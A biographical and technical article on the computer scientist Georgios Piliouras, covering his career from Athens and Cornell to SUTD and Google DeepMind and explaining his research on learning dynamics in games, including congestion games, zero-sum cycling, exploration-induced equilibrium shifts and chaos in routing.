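# Georgios Piliouras: career and research, from game theory at Cornell to AI safety at Google DeepMind

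## Education, posts and honours

Georgios Piliouras is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who studies what happens when many learning agents interact, such as drivers choosing roads, traders in a market or AI programs that train against each other. He has applied the mathematics of these systems to two problems in AI safety: how groups of AI agents behave when each keeps adapting to the others, and how a person can use a debate between two AI systems to check work that is too hard to check alone.

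### From Athens to Google DeepMind

Piliouras received his first degree, a diploma in electrical engineering and computer science, from the National Technical University of Athens in 2004. That October he enrolled in a master's programme in logic and algorithms at the University of Athens, where he wrote a thesis called "Information networks and game theory". *Georgios Piliouras*, a staff profile from his later employer, the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), dates the master's degree to 2005. The programme's own record, MPLA's *Georgios Piliouras*, lists his thesis defence in June 2006 and his graduation in December 2012.

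He then studied at Cornell University, where he received a master's degree in computer science in 2008 and a doctorate in 2010. His supervisor was Éva Tardos, a central figure in algorithmic game theory, the field where computer scientists study strategic behaviour. In his thesis, *A Learning Theoretic Approach To Algorithmic Game Theory*, Piliouras criticised the field's usual practice of judging a system by its worst possible equilibrium. He argued that people and programs that play the same game repeatedly may learn to avoid that outcome.

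He then held two postdoctoral posts. At Georgia Tech he worked in the department of electrical and computer engineering and took part in Physical Intelligence, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built prototype computer architectures modelled on neurons. This work is the only item in his record with little visible connection to the rest. At Caltech he joined the department of computing and mathematical sciences. SUTD also lists visiting positions at CWI, a research centre in Amsterdam, and in the economics departments of Oxford and Johns Hopkins. He spent the autumn of 2015 at Berkeley as a Simons Fellow, in a programme on economics and computation.

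Piliouras had joined SUTD by December 2016, when, according to his personal website, he hosted the Berkeley theorist Christos Papadimitriou there. The university's short biography of him places the Berkeley fellowship before his arrival. That order suggests he joined after autumn 2015, but he may already have had the job when he went to Berkeley. At SUTD he belonged to Engineering Systems and Design, one of the "pillars" that the university has in place of departments. He was still an assistant professor in March 2021 and had become an associate professor by December 2023.

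During his years in Singapore, he also worked with the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, and held a visiting chair at LUISS in Rome. In December 2016 he attended a meeting on AI safety and blockchain at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, seven years before his first paper on AI debate. He spent the autumn of 2018 on a research stay at DeepMind in London. The stay was part of a longer connection with DeepMind. AI Singapore's *Understanding the Behaviour of Learning Algorithms in Zero-sum Games*, a profile from his time as assistant professor, mentions several papers he had already written with DeepMind researchers.

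Piliouras joined Google DeepMind at some point between March 2021, when SUTD described him only as an assistant professor there, and 4 December 2023. By the later date he was both a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at SUTD, according to SCAI's *Georgios Piliouras* (2023), a speaker profile from the Singapore Conference on AI.

His title has since become more senior. On his website, where the newest entry is from December 2025, Piliouras calls himself a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and an adjunct faculty member at SUTD. SUTD's undated profile gives his title there as adjunct associate professor. NeurIPS's *Invited Talk by Georgios Piliouras* (2025), the notice for a workshop talk at one of the main machine learning conferences, still listed both affiliations.

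### Collaborators and students

Piliouras nearly always writes with co-authors. His page on dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, lists 108 conference papers and 21 journal articles through the end of 2024.

At Cornell he wrote with Tardos and Robert Kleinberg, and Katrina Ligett joined the three for a paper in 2011. At Georgia Tech his main collaborator was Jeff Shamma. They published three papers together in 2013 and 2014 and were still publishing together in 2025. Ruta Mehta and Ioannis Panageas worked with him on a 2015 paper that treats natural selection as a learning rule.

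Piliouras gained more co-authors in Singapore. He wrote regularly about blockchains with Stefanos Leonardos, Daniël Reijsbergen and Barnabé Monnot, and wrote one early analysis of Ethereum's security with Vitalik Buterin, the network's co-founder. He studied chaos in games with Thiparat Chotibut, Fryderyk Falniowski, Jakub Bielawski and Michał Misiurewicz. With Papadimitriou and Panayotis Mertikopoulos, he showed that learning agents may cycle without settling. Since 2023 his most frequent co-authors have been Ian Gemp, Luke Marris, Siqi Liu and Marc Lanctot, with whom he writes on computing equilibria and rating AI systems. He works on debate with a separate, smaller group, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, and their first joint paper dates from November 2023.

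Of his former doctoral students, Monnot joined the Ethereum Foundation as a research scientist and by June 2025 was co-leading its work on the protocol, while Sai Ganesh Nagarajan went to EPFL in Lausanne as a postdoc under Ola Svensson. Panageas, whose doctoral committee at Georgia Tech had included Piliouras, came to SUTD as a postdoc and left to work with Costis Daskalakis at MIT. Three other postdocs became assistant professors: James Bailey at Texas A&M and later at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; Yun Kuen Cheung at Royal Holloway, University of London; and Leonardos at King's College London.

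### Honours

The fellowships came first and the paper prizes later, most of them for work with members of his own group.

| Year | Honour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell years | Olin Fellowship | Support at Cornell |
| Caltech years | Wally Baer and Jeri Weiss postdoctoral scholarship | Postdoctoral research in computing and mathematical sciences |
| 2015 | Simons Fellowship, Berkeley | Programme on economics and computation |
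| 2018 | Singapore National Research Foundation (NRF) Fellowship | Project on predicting and controlling large populations of agents |
| 2019 | Best paper, IEEE International Conference on Blockchain and Cryptocurrency | Paper with Leonardos and Reijsbergen |
| 2019 | Best paper, MARBLE (a conference on the mathematics of blockchain economies) | Paper with Nikos Leonardos and Stefanos Leonardos |
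| 2019 | Best paper nomination, AAMAS (the main conference on multi-agent systems) | Paper with Bailey |
| 2021 | Outstanding Paper Award, AAAI (a leading general AI conference) | Paper with Leonardos on exploration |
| 2021 | Best paper, *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management* | PREStO, a framework for comparing blockchain consensus protocols, with Leonardos and Reijsbergen |
| 2022 | Best paper runner-up, AAMAS | Paper with Aleksander Czechowski on where learning agents end up |

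The NRF Fellowship probably helped his research the most, because it gave him time. SUTD's *Georgios Piliouras awarded the Singapore National Research Foundation Fellowship* (2018) describes an international competition, open to all of science and technology, that brings young scientists to Singapore for five years of independent research. His project was titled "Algorithmic Prediction and Practical Control of Large Scale Population Dynamics", and the fellowship helped fund the paper that won at AAAI three years later.

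That paper was *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020). Piliouras and SUTD both call the prize a best paper award, but its official name on AAAI's published list is Outstanding Paper Award. The conference gave two of these awards in its main track that year.

### Games, equilibria and regret

A few terms are needed to follow the prize paper, and nearly everything else Piliouras has written. A game, in this literature, is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of all the players. The stag hunt is a small example. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. These are the payoffs that Leonardos and Piliouras used, with the row hunter's payoff first in each cell:

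| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 2. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 1.5 to 0, although both hunters would prefer the first. These two equilibria are pure, because nobody randomises. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts stag with probability 0.6. Against such a partner, hunting stag yields 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and hunting hare yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8, so neither hunter gains by changing strategy.

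A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The stag hunt is not zero-sum, since the hunters can do well together. An example of a zero-sum game is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one takes both coins if the faces match while the other takes them if they differ. Its only equilibrium has each player showing heads half the time. In his interview with AI Singapore, Piliouras pointed out that zero-sum games are central to much recent AI, including programs that mastered the board game Go by playing against themselves. He also said he was drawn to the subject because one can often model each part of a system quite well, and yet when the parts come together "the global emergent behaviour can, in many cases, be unexpected".

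A no-regret learning rule is one whose long-run average payoff is no worse than that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose a hunter's partner goes for the stag on 40 days out of 100. Hunting hare every day would have earned 40 × 2 + 60 × 1.5 = 170, and hunting stag every day would have earned 120. A hunter who earned 150 therefore has a regret of 20, or 0.2 a day. Under a no-regret rule, any average daily regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the partner does.

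This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Two hunters who keep hunting hare have no regret, because hunting stag would have earned nothing with a partner who never does, yet each gets only half of what they could have had by hunting stag together.

### The AAAI 2021 paper

Leonardos and Piliouras showed that a tiny change in how much learning agents explore can move the whole group from one equilibrium to another, and that the group may stay there after the exploring stops. The move can leave the agents better or worse off by an arbitrarily large factor.

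To explore, here, is to try actions that currently look worse in case they turn out to be better. In the paper's model, which is a smooth version of a common method called Q-learning, two forces act on each agent. One raises the probability of actions that pay more than the agent's average, and the other pulls the probabilities back towards an even spread. The exploration rate $\delta$ is the strength of the second force relative to the first. The agents come to rest where each action $i$ has probability

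$$x_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\delta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\delta}}$$

and $r_i$ is the average payoff of that action against what the others are doing. Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium. With $\delta$ close to zero, these points lie close to Nash equilibria. With $\delta$ very large, everyone picks at random.

The stag hunt shows where the jump comes from. If two hunters who almost always hunt stag share an exploration rate, $\delta$, that slowly rises, at first they hunt stag only a little less often. By the formula, they still do so about 82 per cent of the time when $\delta$ reaches roughly 0.36. Just beyond that value, the cooperative resting point disappears and the pair moves to the only one left, where each hunts stag about 2 per cent of the time. Lowering $\delta$ back to zero does not restore cooperation, because the hare-hunting point exists at every lower value, so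 each hunter's payoff ends at 1.5, down from 3. The paper's subtitle mentions catastrophe theory because that branch of mathematics classifies sudden jumps of this kind.

Agents settle on hare because it is the safer choice. Against a partner who chooses by coin toss, hare yields 1.75 on average and stag yields 1.5, and heavy exploration makes any partner's choices nearly that random. In a game where the safer action is also the better one, the same process moves agents out of a poor equilibrium. In both kinds of game, only one of the two agents needs to explore heavily. When the agents prefer different outcomes, the result is harder to predict, and Leonardos and Piliouras found that it depended on when and how strongly each agent explored.

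The gains and losses from exploration are unlimited in the sense that, for any factor, Leonardos and Piliouras can construct one game in which exploration multiplies the agents' eventual payoffs by at least that much and another in which it divides them by as much. The theorem does not show how often such games occur in practice. Their classification of two-player, two-action coordination games is more useful, because it lets a designer work out from the payoffs whether a burst of exploration will move the agents permanently to the safer equilibrium. In its press release, SUTD (2021) went much further and suggested uses in robotic space missions, healthcare management and automated investing. The experiments only simulate small two-player games, one of them with ten actions for each player, and test nothing close to these uses.

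The paper also contains a guarantee that seems at odds with the stag hunt result, though it applies even to the two hunters who ended up with hare. If the value of exploring is counted as part of an agent's payoff, agents who learn in this way have bounded total regret in every game, so their average regret approaches zero over time.

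## Cornell, Georgia Tech and Caltech: how agents learn decides where they end up

The worst-case approach that Piliouras criticised in his thesis relies on a measure called the price of anarchy, the ratio of the social cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible social cost. If drivers spend a total of 300 hours on the road in the worst equilibrium, and a planner could reduce that to 200 at best, the price of anarchy is 1.5.

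Much of the research on the price of anarchy concerned congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads or machines, and each resource's cost to its users rises with the number of players using it. In the smallest example, two jobs each choose between two machines, and a job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine. If the jobs choose different machines, each has a cost of 1, and neither gains by moving. In another equilibrium, each job chooses by tossing a fair coin. Each job's expected cost is then 1.5, because the other job is on the same machine half the time, and neither can do better by favouring one machine. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.5. With $n$ jobs and $n$ machines, if social cost means the load on the busiest machine, equilibria in which jobs choose machines at random make the price of anarchy grow without limit as $n$ grows.

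The strongest argument for this approach is that it requires very little knowledge of the users. Roughgarden (2015), in *Applications of Learning Theory in Algorithmic Game Theory*, surveyed price-of-anarchy bounds that hold for any sequence of play by no-regret learners, whichever learning rules they use. For instance, in congestion games with linear costs, the average total cost for such players is at most 2.5 times the minimum possible. Piliouras disputed the use of such guarantees as forecasts, but not the guarantees themselves.

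### Why coin-tossing breaks down

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, studied what happens when every player follows one particular rule. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule that raises the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's recent payoff. When payoffs are costs, each player multiplies the probability $p_a$ of action $a$ by $(1-\varepsilon)^{c_a}$, where $c_a$ is the action's cost and $\varepsilon$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The player then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

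$$p_a^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_a\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_a}}{\sum_b p_b\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_b}}$$

Every action loses weight, but cheap actions lose less, so their share grows.

Suppose one of the two jobs chooses machine 1 with probability 0.6, while the other still chooses each machine with probability 0.5. The second job's expected load, counting itself, is now 1.6 on machine 1 and 1.4 on machine 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its probability of choosing machine 2 rises from 0.5 to about 0.505. This slightly lowers the first job's expected load on machine 1, so the first job becomes more likely to choose that machine. These shifts continue until each job has a machine to itself, with a load of 1.

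A congestion game also has a potential, a single number that falls by exactly the amount a player saves when that player alone switches to something cheaper. To compute it, take each machine, add up what it costs with one job, with two jobs and so on up to its actual load, and sum over the machines. The potential is 2 when the jobs split and 3 when they share. If the jobs choose machine 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, its expected value is

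$$2 + pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

At the even mixture, the expected potential is 2.5. It rises to 2.52 if both jobs lean 0.6 towards the same machine, and falls to 2.48 if they lean 0.6 towards different ones. The even mixture is therefore a saddle, and learning in small steps lowers the potential. In every congestion game, the expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so an equilibrium where players randomise can be a saddle or a flat spot but never a strict local minimum.

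Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos called these flat spots weakly stable equilibria. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, when any one randomising player is fixed on a single action they sometimes play, each other randomising player is still indifferent among the actions they mix over. The coin-tossing jobs fail this test because, once one job is fixed on machine 1, the other does strictly better on machine 2. Pure equilibria always pass because no player randomises.

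The theorem shows that in every congestion game, play under multiplicative weights converges to the set of weakly stable equilibria if the learning rates are small enough, even if they are not equal. If the resources' costs are drawn independently at random, then with probability 1 the only weakly stable equilibria are pure, so play converges to pure equilibria in "almost all" congestion games.

The paper's title compares multiplicative weights with what no-regret learning guarantees by itself. Load-balancing games like the one above also have correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players and nobody gains by ignoring it. Some of these equilibria are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. Contrived no-regret rules can lead players to the bad ones, but multiplicative weights avoids them.

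A pure equilibrium can still be bad. In the stag hunt, for example, both players hunting hare is a stable pure equilibrium. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) therefore weighted each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. They used replicator dynamics, the version of multiplicative weights with infinitely small steps, so that play changes continuously. In their stag hunt, about 74 per cent of starting points lead to the safer equilibrium. In a family of coordination games where the price of anarchy grows without limit, in proportion to a parameter $w$, the ratio averaged over starting points stays between 1.15 and 1.21. These averages assume that every starting point is equally likely, which may not hold for real agents, but the method also works with other assumptions.

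### A cycle that beats the equilibrium

The 2009 theorem shows that learners can avoid bad equilibria. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) goes further with a game in which learners do better than they would at its only equilibrium, because they never reach it.

Three players sit in a circle, and each shows heads or tails. Each player earns 0 for matching the player before them, 1 for showing heads against that player's tails, and $M$ for showing tails against that player's heads. If $M = 7$, then in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability 1/8 and expects to earn 7/8, for a total of 2.625.

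The total is low because the players randomise independently. At the equilibrium, all three coins match about 67 per cent of the time, and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, the payoffs are 7, 1 and 0 in some order, which add up to 8.

Now let the player who is earning nothing switch, one at a time:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | Tails | 1, 7, 0 | Player 3 |
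| Heads | Tails | Heads | 0, 7, 1 | Player 1 |
| Tails | Tails | Heads | 7, 0, 1 | Player 2 |
| Tails | Heads | Heads | 7, 1, 0 | Player 3 |
| Tails | Heads | Tails | 0, 1, 7 | Player 1 |
| Heads | Heads | Tails | 1, 0, 7 | Player 2, back to the top |

The coins never all match, so the total is always 8, the most the game allows.

Short-sighted players, who simply jump to their best reply, follow this six-step cycle. Most of the paper is a proof that play also approaches the cycle under replicator dynamics, for any $M$ of at least 7. This happens from every starting point where all actions have positive probability, unless all three players begin with identical probabilities. The proof is awkward because the game has no potential function. The total payoff rises while it is at or below its equilibrium level. Once it is above that level, the proof uses the product $\prod_i x_i^M(1-x_i)$, where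 $x_i$ is player $i$'s probability of heads. This product shrinks to zero, which forces play towards the boundary, where at least one player has nearly stopped randomising. A further argument shows that play then follows the cycle.

The cycle's total is roughly $M/3$ times the equilibrium's, so the ratio grows without limit as $M$ increases. But the theorem covers only the total, not how it is divided. At each stage of the cycle, one player gets 7 of the 8 units and another gets nothing.

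### The thesis, and firms that learn

The three-coin game was constructed to prove a point, but *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, a short survey of this work by Ligett and Piliouras (2011), also discusses markets that economists had long studied. In the Bertrand model, firms set prices, and competition drives their profits to zero at equilibrium. Uri Nadav and Piliouras had shown in 2010 that firms can satisfy the no-regret condition and still make substantial profits, even when there are only two of them.

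Piliouras's thesis, *A Learning Theoretic Approach To Algorithmic Game Theory*, applies the same idea to how inefficient equilibria are, how hard they are to compute, and how to design the rules of a game. The work on inefficiency covers congestion games and extends the favorable results to players with poor information. A related paper, Tardos, Piliouras and Kleinberg (2009), considers jobs that have access to the current delay on every machine but not to the delay they would have suffered on another machine, because their own arrival would have added to it.

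On computation, the thesis replaces the equilibrium with a set of actions for each player, chosen so that every best reply to play within these sets is also in them. The smallest such sets always exist, many natural learning rules lead play into them, and they are quick to compute when the number of players is fixed. But they can be uninformative, as in the game with three coins, where the only such sets include every action.

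The chapter on rules is about what happens when the players can change the game. It uses the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. Two competing firms each make 4 units, sell at a price of 4 and earn 16. If they merge, they make 6 units in total, sell at a price of 6 and earn 18 each.

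*Coalition formation and price of anarchy in Cournot oligopolies* (Immorlica, Markakis and Piliouras, 2010) lets any number of firms form and break such alliances. Firms merge only if all of them benefit, and each alliance then competes as a single no-regret learner and splits its earnings equally. The paper proves that "social welfare", which here means the sum of the firms' payoffs, ends up well above its level at the original equilibrium. The extra money comes from higher prices, and according to the thesis, even the worst stable arrangement can raise prices significantly. In the example with two firms, the merger earns the firms 4 more in total and costs their customers 14.

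### Play that keeps coming back

At Georgia Tech, Piliouras turned to zero-sum games. No outcome in these games is socially better than another, so the question is whether the equilibrium describes what learners do. In *Optimization Despite Chaos* (2014), he and Jeff Shamma studied replicator dynamics on networks of agents whose payoffs always add up to zero. If such a game has an equilibrium in which every player uses every action, play is Poincaré recurrent. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) defines this as almost every path returning arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

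Matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, shows why. Let $p$ be the matcher's probability of heads and $q$ the other player's. Under replicator dynamics, the product

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. If play starts at $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, the product is 0.04. At the equilibrium it would be 0.0625, so play can never get there. Instead the mismatcher drifts towards tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher turns back towards heads, and the pair circles the equilibrium until it returns to where it began.

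Larger networks have a conserved quantity of the same kind, but the path need not form a closed loop. Recurrence then follows from a theorem of Henri Poincaré. After a change of coordinates, a cloud of starting points moves like a fluid that cannot be compressed, in a container of limited size. Because the cloud's volume stays the same, it must eventually flow back over space it has already occupied.

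Much is provable even when nobody can predict the path. In the example, $q(1-q)$ is never more than 0.25, so $p(1-p)$ is never less than 0.16, and the matcher's probability of heads always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. Over a full circuit, each player shows heads half the time on average and breaks even, as at the equilibrium. Piliouras and Shamma looked for simple regions like this one that must contain the long-run play. They pursued the idea with two roboticists at Georgia Tech in *Persistent Patterns*, which sets aside equilibrium and payoffs and looks for lasting regularities in the agents' behaviour.

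### How much depends on the rule

These theorems hold for particular learning rules with small steps, and replicator dynamics is an idealisation with no steps at all. Piliouras and his colleagues supplied much of the evidence that this limitation matters. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) returned to two jobs and two machines, halved the costs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and set $\varepsilon$ just below 1. If both jobs start with a 0.6 probability of choosing machine 1, both probabilities overshoot, going to 0.36, then 0.70, then 0.24, and end up alternating between about 0.86 and 0.14. Any small difference between the two jobs grows from round to round and breaks this cycle. The problem is harder to dismiss with more general costs and many small players, where Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues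 found chaos and large losses as demand rises, in *The route to chaos in routing games*.

Recurrence depends even more on the steps. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) proved that with any constant step, however small, play spirals out to the boundary instead of returning. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three step-by-step rules that all become the continuous replicator dynamics in the limit, and found that they can behave very differently in small congestion games.

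For congestion games there is a fairly good reply. Palaiopanos and colleagues showed that multiplying by $1-\varepsilon c_a$ instead of $(1-\varepsilon)^{c_a}$ lowers the expected potential every round until play comes to rest, for any learning rate that keeps the factor positive. If every action starts with some probability, the resting point is a Nash equilibrium. It need not be a good one. Two identical jobs, for example, would settle on the even mixture, the worst of the three equilibria. In *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023), Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues reached Nash equilibria with a different rule, a form of gradient descent for players who see only the costs of the resources they used. Both results support the claim that learners can settle in congestion games, but neither reproduces the 2009 finding that they avoid the mixed equilibria.

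Learners can also beat an equilibrium without settling in games other than the one with three coins. Czechowski and Piliouras studied games with two actions per player in which each payoff depends on only one other player. They gave conditions under which players using a broad family of learning rules earn at least as much on average as in a Nash equilibrium. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, found a condition under which Q-learning does better than its own equilibrium even if it never converges.

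Where agents end up inevitably depends to some extent on their learning rule. Monnot and Piliouras showed in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* that no-regret play is equivalent to coarse correlated equilibrium, a loose condition under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. If we know only that the agents have no regret, we can predict only that their play will meet this condition. A road planner who cannot know how drivers learn still has good reason to use the price of anarchy, but an engineer who writes the agents' code can choose their learning rule.

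## Singapore: learning agents often never settle

The case for equilibrium is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where it gives each player an average payoff that no opponent can reduce. At SUTD, Piliouras argued that learning agents often fail to settle even in these games. He and his co-authors later argued the same about road traffic, blockchain fees and games in general. They hold that equilibrium often does not describe what learners do, so theorists have to study how learners' strategies change over time.

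### Circles and spirals

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that the circling in matching pennies happens not only under replicator dynamics but under a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Under these rules, each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, then picks the mixture of actions with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for relying on too few of them. One choice of penalty gives replicator dynamics. Play is Poincaré recurrent for every penalty they considered, even if the two players use different ones.

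The theorem assumes that time is continuous and that the game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action. In other zero-sum games, play drifts towards the actions used in equilibria and keeps moving among them, so it settles only if the sole equilibrium is pure. Each player's average regret still shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time played, so low regret is not evidence that play has settled.

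Real programs learn in steps, which turn the circle into the outward spiral that Cheung found. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, measured how far play is from equilibrium by the Kullback-Leibler distance. For one player it is

$$\sum_i x_i^* \ln\frac{x_i^*}{x_i},$$

where $x_i^*$ is the equilibrium probability of action $i$ and $x_i$ the current one. It is zero at equilibrium and grows without limit as a player abandons an action that the equilibrium uses. Bailey and Piliouras added the distances of the two players and proved that under multiplicative weights the sum never falls if the equilibrium uses every action.

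In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 and a step size of 0.5, each player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{0.5 \times \text{payoff}}$ and rescales. Suppose the matcher starts at 0.6 heads and the other player at 0.5. The matcher faces a fair coin and has no reason to move. The other player expects −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so their probability of heads drops to 0.450. The next steps follow in the same way:

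| Step | Matcher's heads | Other player's heads | Summed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0204 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.0254 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.0315 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 0.0390 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.0484 |

The distance grows by about a quarter each round. Replicator dynamics keeps play on a closed curve, but a step of any size along the tangent lands slightly outside it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance would grow by about 1 per cent a round near the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras extended the result to other follow-the-regularised-leader rules, to networks of players and to step sizes that shrink over time.

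### Averages and optimism

The main objection to this work is that, although the theorems are correct, the average of play does converge in zero-sum games. Suppose that in matching pennies the other player showed heads in 60 per cent of all rounds. The matcher could have earned 0.2 a round by always showing heads, so a matcher without regret earned at least that much. The other player then lost at least 0.2 a round, although one of their two fixed actions would have lost nothing. So if neither player has regret, each must show heads half the time on average.

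The average is enough for computing an equilibrium, because a program can run the learning rule and report it. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, by Bailey and Piliouras, supports this use. It shows that when two players with two actions each learn by gradient descent with a fixed step size, their average regret vanishes even though they move away from equilibrium. But the average may not resemble what the players do in any particular round, so it is of little help in predicting how a system of agents will behave next.

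A different reply is to change the learning rule so that play itself converges, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. Daskalakis and Panageas proved this in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) for "optimistic" multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. The optimistic rule replaces the latest payoff with twice the latest payoff minus the one before, as if the latest change were about to repeat. From the same start as in the table, the summed distance goes from 0.0204 to 0.0254, 0.0252, 0.0214 and 0.0163. The correction makes each player change direction slightly earlier, so play spirals inwards.

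According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), the two negative results of 2018 helped prompt a search for such rules. The best possible speed of convergence is still unknown, even for zero-sum games.

Piliouras has since worked on optimistic rules himself and found limits to them. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, by Cheung and Piliouras, tracks the volume of a small set of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs. In zero-sum games, ordinary multiplicative weights makes this volume grow, so tiny differences between starting points become large ones, while the optimistic version makes it shrink. In coordination games the effects are reversed. An engineer who does not know whether the agents' interests clash or coincide therefore cannot safely choose either rule.

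The optimistic rule can also take arbitrarily long to converge in some games with only two actions per player. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If the equilibrium gives some action a very small probability, play spends many rounds near the boundary, where each step makes almost no progress. The number of rounds needed grows exponentially in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and the paper proves that no better analysis can remove this dependence. The players may still come close to equilibrium in terms of payoffs. In every game with two actions per player, the most either player could gain by deviating in the best of the first $T$ rounds shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

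*Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* (2024), by Renato Paes Leme, Piliouras and Jon Schneider, examines whether play must settle when players satisfy a stronger condition than ordinary no-regret. A player has no swap regret if they would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In almost all symmetric zero-sum games, players who start identically and have no swap regret are close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This guarantee can fail if the game is asymmetric, the players start differently or they satisfy only the ordinary no-regret condition.

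*Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), by Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, is about a cruder rule in which players choose the best reply to past play, counting the latest round twice. In zero-sum games with two actions per player, total regret stays below a constant no matter how long they play. Each player always picks a single action rather than randomizing, so in matching pennies their play can never settle at the mixed equilibrium.

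Both sides now agree on most of the mathematics for zero-sum games, but they differ over how much the convergent rules show about agents in general. Bailey and Piliouras regarded such rules as carefully tailored to seek equilibrium, which makes them good algorithms but weaker evidence about people or programs that nobody designed for that purpose. However, convergence results are being extended beyond zero-sum games. Piliouras co-wrote a paper showing that suitable optimistic rules converge in harmonic games, a broad class in which players' interests conflict. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) adds convergence rates.

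### Chaos on two roads

Non-convergence costs the players little in matching pennies, where they break even on average. In congestion games everyone can lose. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, published in *PNAS*, studied a very large population that chooses between two roads and learns by multiplicative weights. If all drivers learn alike and a share $x$ takes the first road, the share in the next round is

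$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the equilibrium share, and $a$ combines the learning rate with the amount of traffic. Doubling the traffic therefore has the same effect on $a$ as doubling the speed at which drivers respond.

With $b = 0.3$, drivers who start near the equilibrium return to it if $a$ is below about 9.5. At $a = 11$ they overshoot so far that the share on the first road alternates between 10 and 50 per cent. The cost of using the first road is 0.7 times its share of the traffic, and the cost of using the second is 0.3 times its share, so every driver's cost at equilibrium is 0.21. The alternation raises the average cost to 0.25.

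As $a$ rises, the number of steps in the cycle doubles repeatedly and chaos follows. The theorem uses Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires uncountably many starting points from which any two paths come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. Bielawski and colleagues proved that this chaos occurs whenever the two roads have different costs and all drivers learn fast enough. If all drivers learn slowly, play converges. Chotibut and colleagues had shown the route to chaos for identical drivers, and *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) had extended it to more learning rules. The *PNAS* paper allows drivers with different starting points and learning rates.

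However erratically the share on the first road moves, its average over time converges to $b$, and the two roads have the same average cost. The El Farol bar problem in economics shows a similar pattern. People want to visit a bar only if fewer than 60 per cent of the others go, and in simulations attendance never settles but averages 60 per cent.

The same averages show the model's weakest point. In the example with $a = 11$, a driver who stuck to either road would face an average delay of 0.21, 16 per cent less than the model's drivers do. The model's drivers are therefore not no-regret learners, and one might expect them to notice the swings and react less. Standard convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming a learning rate that is small relative to the greatest possible congestion. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) object in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price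 of Anarchy* that this makes agents ever less responsive to actual delays as the population grows. Which assumption is right depends on how the agents behave, which neither proof can establish.

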